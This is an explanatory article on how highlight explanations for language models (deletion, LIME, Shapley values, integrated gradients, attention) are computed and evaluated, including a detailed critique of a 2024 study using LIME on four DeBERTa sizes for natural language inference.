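# Can highlighted words fully explain a language model's decision?

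## What highlight explanations are and how they are computed

A highlight explanation marks the words in an input text that mattered to a language model's output. For example, if a model labels a film review negative, the explanation might highlight "waste" and "boring", and the reader takes those words as the reasons for the label. Researchers have several quite different methods for choosing which words to highlight, and these can select different words for the same model and text. How much of a decision a highlight can explain therefore depends partly on the method that produced it.

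A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible output. The possible outputs are candidates for the next token in text generation, and labels such as "positive" and "negative" in classification. Most highlighting methods explain one of these probabilities by estimating how much each input token raised or lowered it.

### The inference task

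Much of the research on highlights uses natural language inference (NLI), a classification task whose input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and contradiction if it is definitely not true. These are the criteria that Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give for SNLI, a widely used collection of about 570,000 English sentence pairs. Consider the constructed premise "A man plays a guitar on a stage" with three hypotheses:

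| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A man plays an instrument | entailment | A guitar is an instrument |
| The man is a professional musician | neutral | Amateurs play on stages too |
| The man is asleep | contradiction | Nobody plays a guitar while asleep |

### Masks, scores and their sources

A highlight can be either a mask, which marks each input token as highlighted or not, or a list of scores. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, use the first form, defining highlights as subsets of the input that explain a prediction. They avoid the older word "rationale" because it implies human-like intent. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the second form, written as a = (a₁, …, aₙ) for an input of n tokens. Each aᵢ is a real number called an attribution score, an estimate of that token's contribution to the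 output.

For the hypothesis "The man is asleep", a mask might select "plays" and "asleep". A list of scores might put "asleep" well above "plays", leave "stage" near zero and give a negative value to any token that counted against the label. Keeping only the tokens with the highest scores turns the list into a mask, but this discards the sizes and signs, so the scores can't be recovered from the mask.

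People also produce highlights. For *e-SNLI* (2018), an extension of SNLI, annotators marked the words they considered essential to each label and then wrote a justification. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that describes the collection, the instructions required annotators to mark at least one premise word in an entailment pair. In a neutral pair, they had to mark a hypothesis word and could not mark any in the premise. For the neutral hypothesis "The man is a professional musician", they could mark "professional" but not "guitar", which was in the premise. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that they marked 18% of the words overall. The annotators worked without a model, so their highlights record what people think justifies a label.

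When the highlight is supposed to explain a model, it usually comes from a post-hoc method, which someone applies to an already trained model and which plays no part in the model's decision. In a select-predict model, by contrast, one part selects some of the tokens, and a second part predicts the label from those tokens alone. If the first part passes on only "plays" and "asleep", then "stage" cannot have influenced the second part. This restriction does not always reduce accuracy. In *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (2024), a model of this kind scored 94.2 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, against 93 for a model that received the full text. Still, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that claims of built-in interpretability need the same testing as any others. The selecting part is also a model,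 and its choices remain unexplained.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these highlights can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by how closely the highlights match ones made by humans.

In the example of the sleeping guitarist, most people would mark "plays" and "asleep", because those words contradict each other, but a model can label the pair correctly without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it labeled 67% of the test set correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have given 34%. The hypotheses alone can predict the label because of how they were written. Crowd workers had to invent a contradicting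 sentence for each premise, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity. In *HypoNLI* (2020), 97.5% of the SNLI hypotheses that fit a pattern with "dog" and "sleeping" are labeled contradiction. The word "instrument" is among the strongest signs of entailment, because workers often replaced a specific noun with a general one.

Suppose a classifier of this kind has learned to treat "asleep" as a sign of contradiction. The faithful highlight is "asleep" alone, which will seem incomplete to a reader. A highlight of both "plays" and "asleep" is far more plausible but false, because the classifier never received the word "plays".

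This problem can also affect models that receive the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that fastText had labelled correctly and pairs it had not. The best of three full NLI models they tested reached 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Hard pairs may be harder for other reasons, so the gap does not prove that the models ignored the premise, but it is a good reason to doubt a highlight that merely looks right. The regularities persist in more recent work. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that most strongly signal contradiction to a hypothesis-only model.

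Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that strict faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation approximates the model's process and therefore loses information. They call instead for a graded measure that would let researchers say when a method is faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs.

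### Deleting a token

The simplest way to score a token is to take it out. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for input x. Delete token i, run the model again, and take the difference:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A positive score means the token supported the label. An input of n tokens needs n + 1 runs of the model. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) uses a version of this procedure called "leave-one-out", which adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all labels, instead of just one, and halves the sum. Other versions replace the token or cover it with a neutral placeholder, which avoids some of the broken sentences that deletion causes.

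The following numbers are invented probabilities of contradiction for the premise about the guitarist and the hypothesis "The man is asleep". Every word except "plays" and "asleep" stays in place.

| Which of the two words remain | Probability of contradiction (invented) |
|---|---|
| "plays" and "asleep" | 0.90 |
| "asleep" only | 0.50 |
| "plays" only | 0.10 |
| neither | 0.10 |

Deleting "asleep" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, so its score is 0.80. Deleting "plays" lowers it from 0.90 to 0.50, so its score is 0.40. The two scores add up to 1.20, although deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.80. Each deletion score is measured separately, so the scores do not necessarily divide the output among the tokens.

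### LIME

The deletion method tests one token at a time, leaving all the others in place. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes many combinations of words and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a simple model meant to imitate the complex one near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier.

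The method first rewrites the text as a row of ones and zeros, where one means that a word is present. It then draws random subsets of the words and runs the original model on each reduced text. Every result gets a weight that falls with the distance D between the reduced text and the original, by the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally LIME picks out at most K words, a limit that keeps the explanation readable, and fits a linear formula to the weighted results:

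g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K

Here each z is the one or zero for a word, and the coefficients w are the scores. The time needed to compute an explanation depends on how fast the original model runs. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction by Inception, a neural network for images, took around ten minutes.

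With only two words in play there are four possible texts, so no random drawing is necessary. Let the complete text have weight 1, the texts with one word missing 0.5 each, and the text with both missing 0.25 (invented weights again). The best-fitting formula is then

probability of contradiction ≈ −0.08 + 0.27 × (plays present) + 0.67 × (asleep present)

LIME would report 0.67 for "asleep" and 0.27 for "plays". The formula gives 0.86 for the complete text, close to the model's 0.90. For the text with neither word, it gives −0.08, which can't be a probability, while the model gives 0.10. The fit is best where the weight is greatest, as intended.

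Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model can be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful, and they suggested reporting the quality of the fit along with the scores. Highlights seldom include this measure. LIME's mathematical guarantees are also narrow. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows, and shows that these values are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. It leaves more complex models to future work.

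### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of choice, and another choice would have changed the scores. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, remove part of that freedom. In a game they divide a payoff among players who earned it together; for a language model the players are tokens and the payoff is the output. Write N for the set of all n tokens and f(S) for the output when only the tokens in S are present. The score of token i is

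φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that does not contain i. The second bracket is the token's marginal contribution, the change it makes when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight, and its effect is to average the contribution over all orders in which the tokens could arrive.

The example has two possible orders. If "plays" is added first, the output stays at 0.10, and adding "asleep" then raises it by 0.80. If "asleep" is added first, it raises the output by 0.40, and "plays" raises it by another 0.40. The average contributions are 0.20 for "plays" and 0.60 for "asleep". They sum to exactly 0.80, the difference between the output for the complete text and the output for the text without either word.

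| Method | "plays" | "asleep" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The three methods agree on the order of the words and on nothing else, with the same invented model behind every row.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued for preferring the last row. They noticed that LIME and several other methods all produce an additive model, which is a constant plus one term for each feature of the input. They set three requirements for the terms. The terms must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its score must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's procedure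 return Shapley values. In the example, these weights force the line through 0.90 and 0.10 exactly and spread the remaining error evenly over the two words. The proof identifies the best additive explanation by these requirements, but it does not establish that an additive explanation suits the model.

Their method, SHAP, must also define what it means for a token to be absent, because most models cannot process an input with missing tokens. SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing tokens might have had, given the ones that remain. In practice, implementations approximate this average. They also approximate the sum by sampling subsets of the words, because the number of subsets doubles with each added word. The guitarist's premise and the hypothesis have 12 words between them, which gives 4,096 subsets.

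### Integrated gradients

Another family of methods uses gradients computed inside the network. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Gradients alone can mislead because they can miss an input that affected the output. For example, suppose a function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is zero and x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

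Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. For each coordinate i,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where F is the model's output and α marks the position on the path. For the flat function above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, it gives x the full credit of 1. For text the recommended baseline sets every embedding to zero, and adding up the results for the coordinates of one token yields that token's score. All scores together equal the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300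 steps along the path usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

Sundararajan and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of zero for both and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method gives each input half. They called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Their claims that a set of desirable properties uniquely determines integrated gradients did not entirely hold up. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) refer to published counterexamples and supply other sets of properties that do determine it uniquely. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions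 between input features or the logic the network uses.

### Attention weights

Many language models already contain numbers that resemble token scores. An attention mechanism computes a weighted average of the tokens' internal representations, using positive weights that add up to 1. A highlight explanation can colour the words with the largest weights. Unlike LIME and SHAP scores, these weights are part of the model's own computation. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether they explain the output.

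Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, which process a text token by token and were common before today's large models. On SNLI, the attention weights agreed only modestly with deletion scores, with an average rank correlation of about 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For one negative film review, they found a second set of weights that favoured entirely different words but left the prediction unchanged. They argued that if either "waste" or "was" can receive the weight without changing the prediction, neither highlight should be believed.

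Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding on correlation but disputed the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had swapped the weights after training, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce substitute weights, then used both the original and substitute weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the substitutes. Attention therefore carries information about which words matter. This does not make it a complete account of the decision, and Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that it provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

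Attention weights also have simpler limits as highlights. In Jain and Wallace's NLI model, attention covers only the premise, so an attention highlight cannot mark "asleep". Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network, a token can also affect the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, which an attention weight doesn't measure. Current models have many layers of attention, and someone has to choose how to merge them into a single score for each token. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which compares attention with post-hoc methods mathematically, notes that both sides in 2019 had relied mainly on experiments.

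### Why highlights became popular

Deletion, LIME and the general form of SHAP need only a model's outputs, while integrated gradients and attention need access to its internals. None of these post-hoc methods requires retraining, which makes it easy to compare models. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024), for example, applies LIME to four sizes of one NLI model, from 22 million to 304 million parameters. Sun reports that researchers have since adapted the main methods to models that generate text, where the output to explain may be many tokens long.

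Highlights also link the output to words the user can see in the text. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on texts outside its training set. For one post, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words were enough to show that the classifier would fail elsewhere, so a list of the words that mattered can explain this kind of fault without showing how the classifier combined them.

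The third attraction of highlights is that a computer can grade them in bulk. Their overlap with human markings, such as those in e-SNLI, measures plausibility, and rerunning the model without the highlighted words tests faithfulness. *ERASER* (2019) put seven datasets with human-marked passages into one format and added scores of both kinds, so that researchers could compare methods on equal terms. *ERASER* describes its scores as reasonable but says that measuring faithfulness still needs work.

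## The argument that highlighting is not enough

In a 2024 workshop paper, *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Henning Heyen and four colleagues at University College London scored highlights for faithfulness and plausibility across four sizes of one language model. Faithfulness tended to rise with model size, but plausibility, measured by agreement with human highlights, did not. From these results and a closer look at neutral sentence pairs, they argued that highlights lack expressiveness, meaning that highlights cannot represent enough of the differences between model behaviours. They wrote that highlighting "may not be sufficient to fully explain LLMs". This conclusion is plausible, but most of their evidence addresses a different question.

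### The experiment

The four models are DeBERTaV3 models with 22, 44, 86 and 304 million parameters (the values that training adjusts). All had already been trained on two NLI collections, SNLI and MNLI. Heyen and colleagues explained the models' predictions on MNLI, e-SNLI and CoS-e, a set of common-sense questions with five candidate answers each. One CoS-e question is where a sloppy eater left a mess, with a sailboat, a desk, a closet, a table and an apartment as the candidates. The models had not been trained on such questions, so the software turned each one into an inference problem.

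The researchers ran LIME on 100 test items from each dataset. They explained the label the model predicted, even when it was wrong. They limited the sample because running LIME on 100 CoS-e items took more than four and a half hours with the largest model.

They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted tokens disappear:

COMP(x, c, t) = p(c | x) − p(c | x without its top t tokens)

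Here c is the predicted class, and t is the share of tokens deleted, starting with those LIME scored highest. Heyen and colleagues computed the fall for t = 10%, 30% and 50% and combined the three results. Their formula sums them, but they describe the result as an average. The reported scores fit an average, because they are all below 1 and a sum could reach 3.

Their measure of plausibility was intersection over union, which compares the set A of tokens that people marked with the set B of LIME's top tokens:

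IOU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a person marks "plays" and "asleep" and LIME's top two words are "asleep" and "man", the sets share one of three distinct words, so the score is 0.33. LIME scores every token, so someone has to decide how many of its top tokens to compare. Heyen and colleagues used the average share of the input that annotators had marked, which was 19% in e-SNLI and 26% in CoS-e. They had no human highlights for MNLI.

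| Dataset | Measure | 22M | 44M | 86M | 304M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| MNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| e-SNLI | Accuracy | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| e-SNLI | Overlap with people (IOU) | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| CoS-e | Accuracy | 0.331 | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.378 |
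| CoS-e | Comprehensiveness | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| CoS-e | Overlap with people (IOU) | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |

The largest model has the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets, but only the rise on CoS-e is clear, at about three times its standard error if the samples are treated as independent. The rises on MNLI and e-SNLI are between one and two standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

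The overlap scores are better than chance, though they look low. For two sets of equal size, a score of 0.25 means two out of every five marked words match. Marking 19% of the words at random would score roughly 0.10.

### Agreement with people

Heyen and colleagues reasoned that as a model gets better at the task, the words LIME highlights should overlap more with the words humans highlight. The overlap did not grow, so they inferred some "misalignment" between LIME's explanations and the models' internal processes.

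One weakness is that accuracy on e-SNLI rose by only 1.2 percentage points between the smallest and largest models, or about one more correct answer per 100. Even if the model's highlight for that answer matched the human one exactly, the average overlap would hardly change.

The inference also assumes that a more accurate model relies on the words that people would mark. Models can find the right label in other ways, as the classifiers that never saw the premise showed. *e-SNLI* reports an experiment with two networks that saw only the hypothesis, one trained to predict the label and the other to write a justification. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network predicted 66 labels correctly, while the second network's justifications scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit. A faithful highlight for the first network would therefore agree poorly with the human marks.

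Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested the assumption by giving human highlights to models of different strengths. They compared RoBERTa, a language model of the same general type as DeBERTa, with a recurrent network and two classic classifiers. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of six datasets the human highlights alone preserved its predictions less well than they preserved a classic classifier's. Deleting the highlights affected RoBERTa more, so the results are mixed. They give no reason to expect more accurate models to agree more with people.

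The overlap measure also has problems. Annotators differed widely in how many words they marked, while LIME always selected the same share. If a person marked one word and LIME selected four, the overlap could not exceed 0.25, even if LIME's list included that word. In neutral pairs, annotators could not mark premise words, so every premise word that LIME selected lowered the score, whatever its role in the model. Neutral pairs had the lowest overlap of the three labels for all four models, between 0.211 and 0.244.

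Flat agreement could therefore mean that LIME described the models badly, or that it accurately described models that rely on cues people ignore. Comprehensiveness was supposed to distinguish between these explanations, and it had gone up. Heyen and colleagues acknowledged that their two findings seemed contradictory and looked for a fault in comprehensiveness.

### Neutral pairs

They split the comprehensiveness scores by label. Each figure below is an average over 32 to 36 sentence pairs, with a standard error of up to 0.057.

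| Dataset | Parameters | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 22M | 0.810 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| MNLI | 44M | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.794 |
| MNLI | 86M | 0.895 | 0.768 | 0.728 |
| MNLI | 304M | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.789 |
| e-SNLI | 22M | 0.805 | 0.713 | 0.663 |
| e-SNLI | 44M | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.652 |
| e-SNLI | 86M | 0.808 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| e-SNLI | 304M | 0.759 | 0.809 | 0.768 |

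Neutral pairs scored below contradictions in seven of the eight comparisons. Heyen and colleagues suggested that removing the highlighted tokens from a neutral pair can leave another neutral pair. For example, if the premise is "A man plays a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "The man is a professional musician", removing "professional" leaves "The man is a musician", which might also be true or false. A sensible model would call both versions neutral. Its probability for "neutral" would barely change, so a correct highlight of "professional" would receive a low score.

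This is a conjecture, since Heyen and colleagues do not report how often the label survived. The neutral scores in the table lie between 0.652 and 0.794, so deletion typically removed most of the label's probability, which suggests that the label usually did not survive. On MNLI, entailment pairs scored lower than neutral ones for both the smallest and the largest model. Entailment can survive deletion too, because "A man plays" follows from the premise just as "A man plays an instrument" does. The pattern on MNLI looks more like unusually high scores for contradictions than a weakness peculiar to neutral pairs.

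A more testable explanation is that the model has a default label. If a model leans towards "neutral" when it receives no text, deleting words moves every input towards "neutral". This lowers the probability of a "contradiction" prediction but has little effect on a "neutral" one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) observed in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that a prediction is harder to overturn if the model gives the same class to an empty input. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues proposed dividing a highlight's comprehensiveness by the fall in probability from deleting the whole text.

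Consider two invented predictions, each with a probability of 0.90:

| Predicted label | After deleting the highlight | Empty input | Comprehensiveness | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The uncorrected scores make the neutral highlight look far worse. The corrected scores are close because both highlights account for nearly all the probability that deletion could remove. When Carton and colleagues applied this correction to FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a large difference between the labels disappeared. On e-SNLI, the fall from full to empty input varied considerably by label, although human highlights already had fairly similar comprehensiveness across labels before the correction. Heyen and colleagues report no results for empty inputs, so nobody can apply the correction to their figures.

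Even if the conjecture is right, it identifies a problem with the measure. A highlight of "professional" might mark exactly the word that mattered and still score poorly. Heyen and colleagues concluded directly from the low scores of neutral pairs that highlights lack expressiveness, but low scores on a flawed measure are weak evidence for that claim.

### What deleting words can establish

Comprehensiveness has a companion measure, sufficiency, which keeps the highlighted tokens and deletes everything else:

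SUFF(x, c) = p(c | x) − p(c | highlighted tokens only)

In this version, a low value is good because it means the highlight alone preserves the prediction. The two measures detect different mistakes. In the invented model of the sleeping guitarist, comprehensiveness is 0.80 whether the highlight is "asleep" alone or both "asleep" and "plays", so it doesn't show that the shorter highlight is missing "plays". Sufficiency does show this, since removing "plays" gives a value of 0.40, with the other words left in place for simplicity.

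When deletion changes the output substantially, at least one of the deleted tokens affected the output for that text with that deletion method. A small change is harder to interpret. One Wikipedia comment in Carton and colleagues' data contained two personal attacks, and the annotator had marked only one. The marked attack was good evidence for the model's prediction, since it was enough to preserve that prediction completely. But its comprehensiveness was almost zero, because deleting it left the other attack in place and lowered the probability by only 0.001.

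Deletion also creates texts unlike anything in the training data. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), researchers removed unimportant words one at a time for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining text was often one or two words that made no sense to people, yet the models of the time were as confident as before. A nonsensical fragment can therefore pass a test of sufficiency. The researchers blamed overconfidence, since the models had never learned to lower their confidence on inputs that fit no label.

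Highlighted words can also be necessary for a model's prediction without being sufficient for it. In one pair from e-SNLI, a man sits on a couch in the premise and lies on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which seems right. Carton and colleagues found that deleting the two words lowered the probability of the label by 0.999, but the two words alone preserved almost none of it. They attributed this to the model's failure to learn the rule that people would expect. Two isolated words may also be too unlike a sentence pair for the model to classify them correctly.

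Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can be manipulated because unnatural inputs influence them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), researchers added an algorithm designed to raise a model's scores on both measures. On a dataset of medical evidence, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, stayed at 58.2. After such a change, a high comprehensiveness or sufficiency score is not evidence that a highlight is good.

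Changing the measure can also reverse the ranking of two explanations. Chan and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" and compared four highlighting methods. LIME came last on sufficiency but first on a measure that counts how many top-ranked tokens must be removed before the predicted class changes. A method that scores words by deleting them one at a time came first on sufficiency and last on the other measure.

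To find out which measures deserve trust, Chan and colleagues generated 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of model and dataset, with one explanation in each pair from a real method and the other made of random scores. They then counted how often each of six measures gave the real method the better score. For BERT, an earlier language model, comprehensiveness did so 76.7% of the time and sufficiency 73.6%. Another measure, which checks whether deleting the single top token changes the class, did so only 8.1% of the time, mainly because the class seldom changes. Heyen and colleagues chose comprehensiveness because it had the best average, but in almost a quarter of the BERT pairs it did not score the real method better than random numbers.

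The test also assumes that LIME and the other real methods are more faithful than chance. Chan and colleagues recognised that they could not guarantee this without already having a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. The success rate depends on the setting, too. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a rate of only 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness, and 0.529 for a softer form that accounts for the size of the attribution scores. In that study, the highlighting methods that scored best also differed from one measure to another.

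### Comparing models of different sizes

Heyen and colleagues used comprehensiveness to compare models, which needs more than a good ranking of explanations for a single model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that the comparison can fail even when every explanation is perfect. They deleted tokens one at a time in order of importance and averaged the fall in the output over all steps. They applied this to small artificial models with four inputs, each either 0 or 1:

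- Model 1: 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- Model 2: 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when all inputs are 1. Because they are linear, the coefficients are the correct attribution scores. Deleting Model 1's inputs one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For Model 2, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Model 2 scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

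How a model combines its inputs also matters. Edin and colleagues constructed one model that outputs 0.7 if either x₁ or x₂ is present and adds 0.3 if either x₃ or x₄ is present. A second model requires both inputs in each pair. No order of deletion can score above 0.6 on the first model, because each input has a substitute. The score can reach 0.925 on the second, because deleting one input from a pair lowers the output as much as deleting both.

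These limits differ for real language models too. On one dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the former and poor for the latter. Edin and colleagues proposed rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any deletion order could produce for the same model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

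Correct explanations for Models 1 and 2 both score 1 on this scale. Finding the exact limits requires testing every order, and a text of only 12 words has about 479 million. Edin and colleagues therefore also developed an approximate search. In their experiments with 12 language models, rescaling could change which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. They found 11 studies in leading conferences and journals that had compared models without rescaling the scores.

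The comparison of DeBERTa models has the same weakness. The rise from 0.726 to 0.778 on e-SNLI could mean LIME explains the larger model more faithfully, or that the larger model relies on fewer tokens or combines them differently. Rescaling would help tell these possibilities apart, but it would not make the shortened texts more natural.

### Relations between words

Heyen and colleagues gave one more reason for their conclusion, and this one is about highlights themselves. They wrote that concepts such as token dependencies and logical relations "can hardly be expressed by highlighted tokens". Their experiment doesn't test this claim, since neither score measures how tokens work together. The argument rests on the form of the explanation, and it is the strongest part of their case.

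In a constructed example, the premise "A dog chases a cat" entails the hypothesis "A dog chases a cat" but not "A cat chases a dog". A model that labels both correctly must have used "dog", "chases" and "cat" in each, so a mask will mark the same three words both times. The labels differ because of who chases whom, which the mask does not record.

Sun gives a fact-checking example in which the important tokens include "Rodney" and "California". The evidence supports the claim partly because "Rodney" appears in both, but highlighting each occurrence separately doesn't show that the model matched them. Attribution scores add sizes and signs, but a single number per token can't represent a connection between two tokens. Sun also describes highlights that mark pairs of tokens or pairs of longer passages, so the objection applies to ordinary highlights but not necessarily to every kind.

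*e-SNLI* had already built this idea into its instructions. Annotators had to write a justification that used some of the words they had highlighted and also some they had not, because "a correct explanation would need to articulate a link between the keywords". In one example, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The justification was that holding a stick implies using hands. "Hands" does not appear as a separate word in either sentence, so no highlight could mark it.

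Readers often infer how highlighted words are related. Anyone who sees "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" highlighted together will understand the contradiction. But readers infer this from their own knowledge of the world, and the model may have connected the words differently or not at all.

### Missing words

Neutral pairs have a further problem that no change of measure will fix. "The man is a professional musician" is neutral because the premise does not mention his profession, and there is no token to highlight for something the premise leaves out.

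*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* reports that neutral pairs often confused even human annotators. They tended to look for details in the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, instead of details in the hypothesis that were missing from the premise. The ban on highlighting premise words in neutral pairs was partly meant to prevent this confusion. In one neutral pair from e-SNLI, the premise describes a child on a swing and a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis describes a mother playing with her daughter. The justification is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". Annotators could highlight "daughter" and "mother", but not "child" and "woman", the words whose vagueness made the pair neutral.

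A reader who knows the label can take such a highlight on "mother" to mean that the premise fails to support the word. In a contradiction, the same kind of mark means that the premise rules the word out, so the reader needs the label to tell the two meanings apart. An experimenter could show that the answer depended on missing information by adding that information to the premise. For example, if the premise said that a professional musician was playing the guitar, a good model should change its answer to entailment. But highlighting the original text still couldn't show this dependence, because the missing information isn't there to mark.

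Carton and colleagues call this pattern "evidence through absence" and measured it in the human highlights. Annotators marked close to 40% of the tokens in e-SNLI's entailment pairs and 16% in its neutral pairs. The contrast is greater in the Wikipedia comments, where annotators marked personal attacks. The correct highlight for a comment without an attack is normally empty, so all harmless comments have the same explanation, even though a model might have classified them as harmless for quite different reasons.

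### A test with known answers

All the measures above are limited because there is no correct answer to compare a highlight with. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) created situations in which they knew part of the answer. They asked if highlights can show whether a model got a fact from a passage in the input or from its training.

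The researchers first asked the model a question without any passage, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The answer from memory is "Newport". They then added a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it still answered "Newport", it had relied on memory. In other versions, they supplied two passages with different false answers, such as Ankara and Calgary, or included a passage about an unrelated organisation. They also reversed the two passages to test whether their order mattered.

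The experiment used four datasets and five models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues compared four ways to produce highlights:

- replacing each token in turn with a placeholder;
- integrated gradients;
- the weights of one attention head, which is a single attention unit, in the last layer;
- MechLight, a new method that finds the attention head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival, then displays that head's weights.

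The study measured what the highlights revealed by calculating how much the five highest scores in each passage reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer. A reduction of 100% would mean that the scores always revealed the source. With a single conflicting passage, token replacement typically reduced the uncertainty by 19.8% and MechLight by 16.5%, while integrated gradients and the last-layer attention head each reduced it by about 9%. With two passages, where the task was to tell which one the model had used, MechLight reduced the uncertainty by 24.9% and token replacement by 17.9%.

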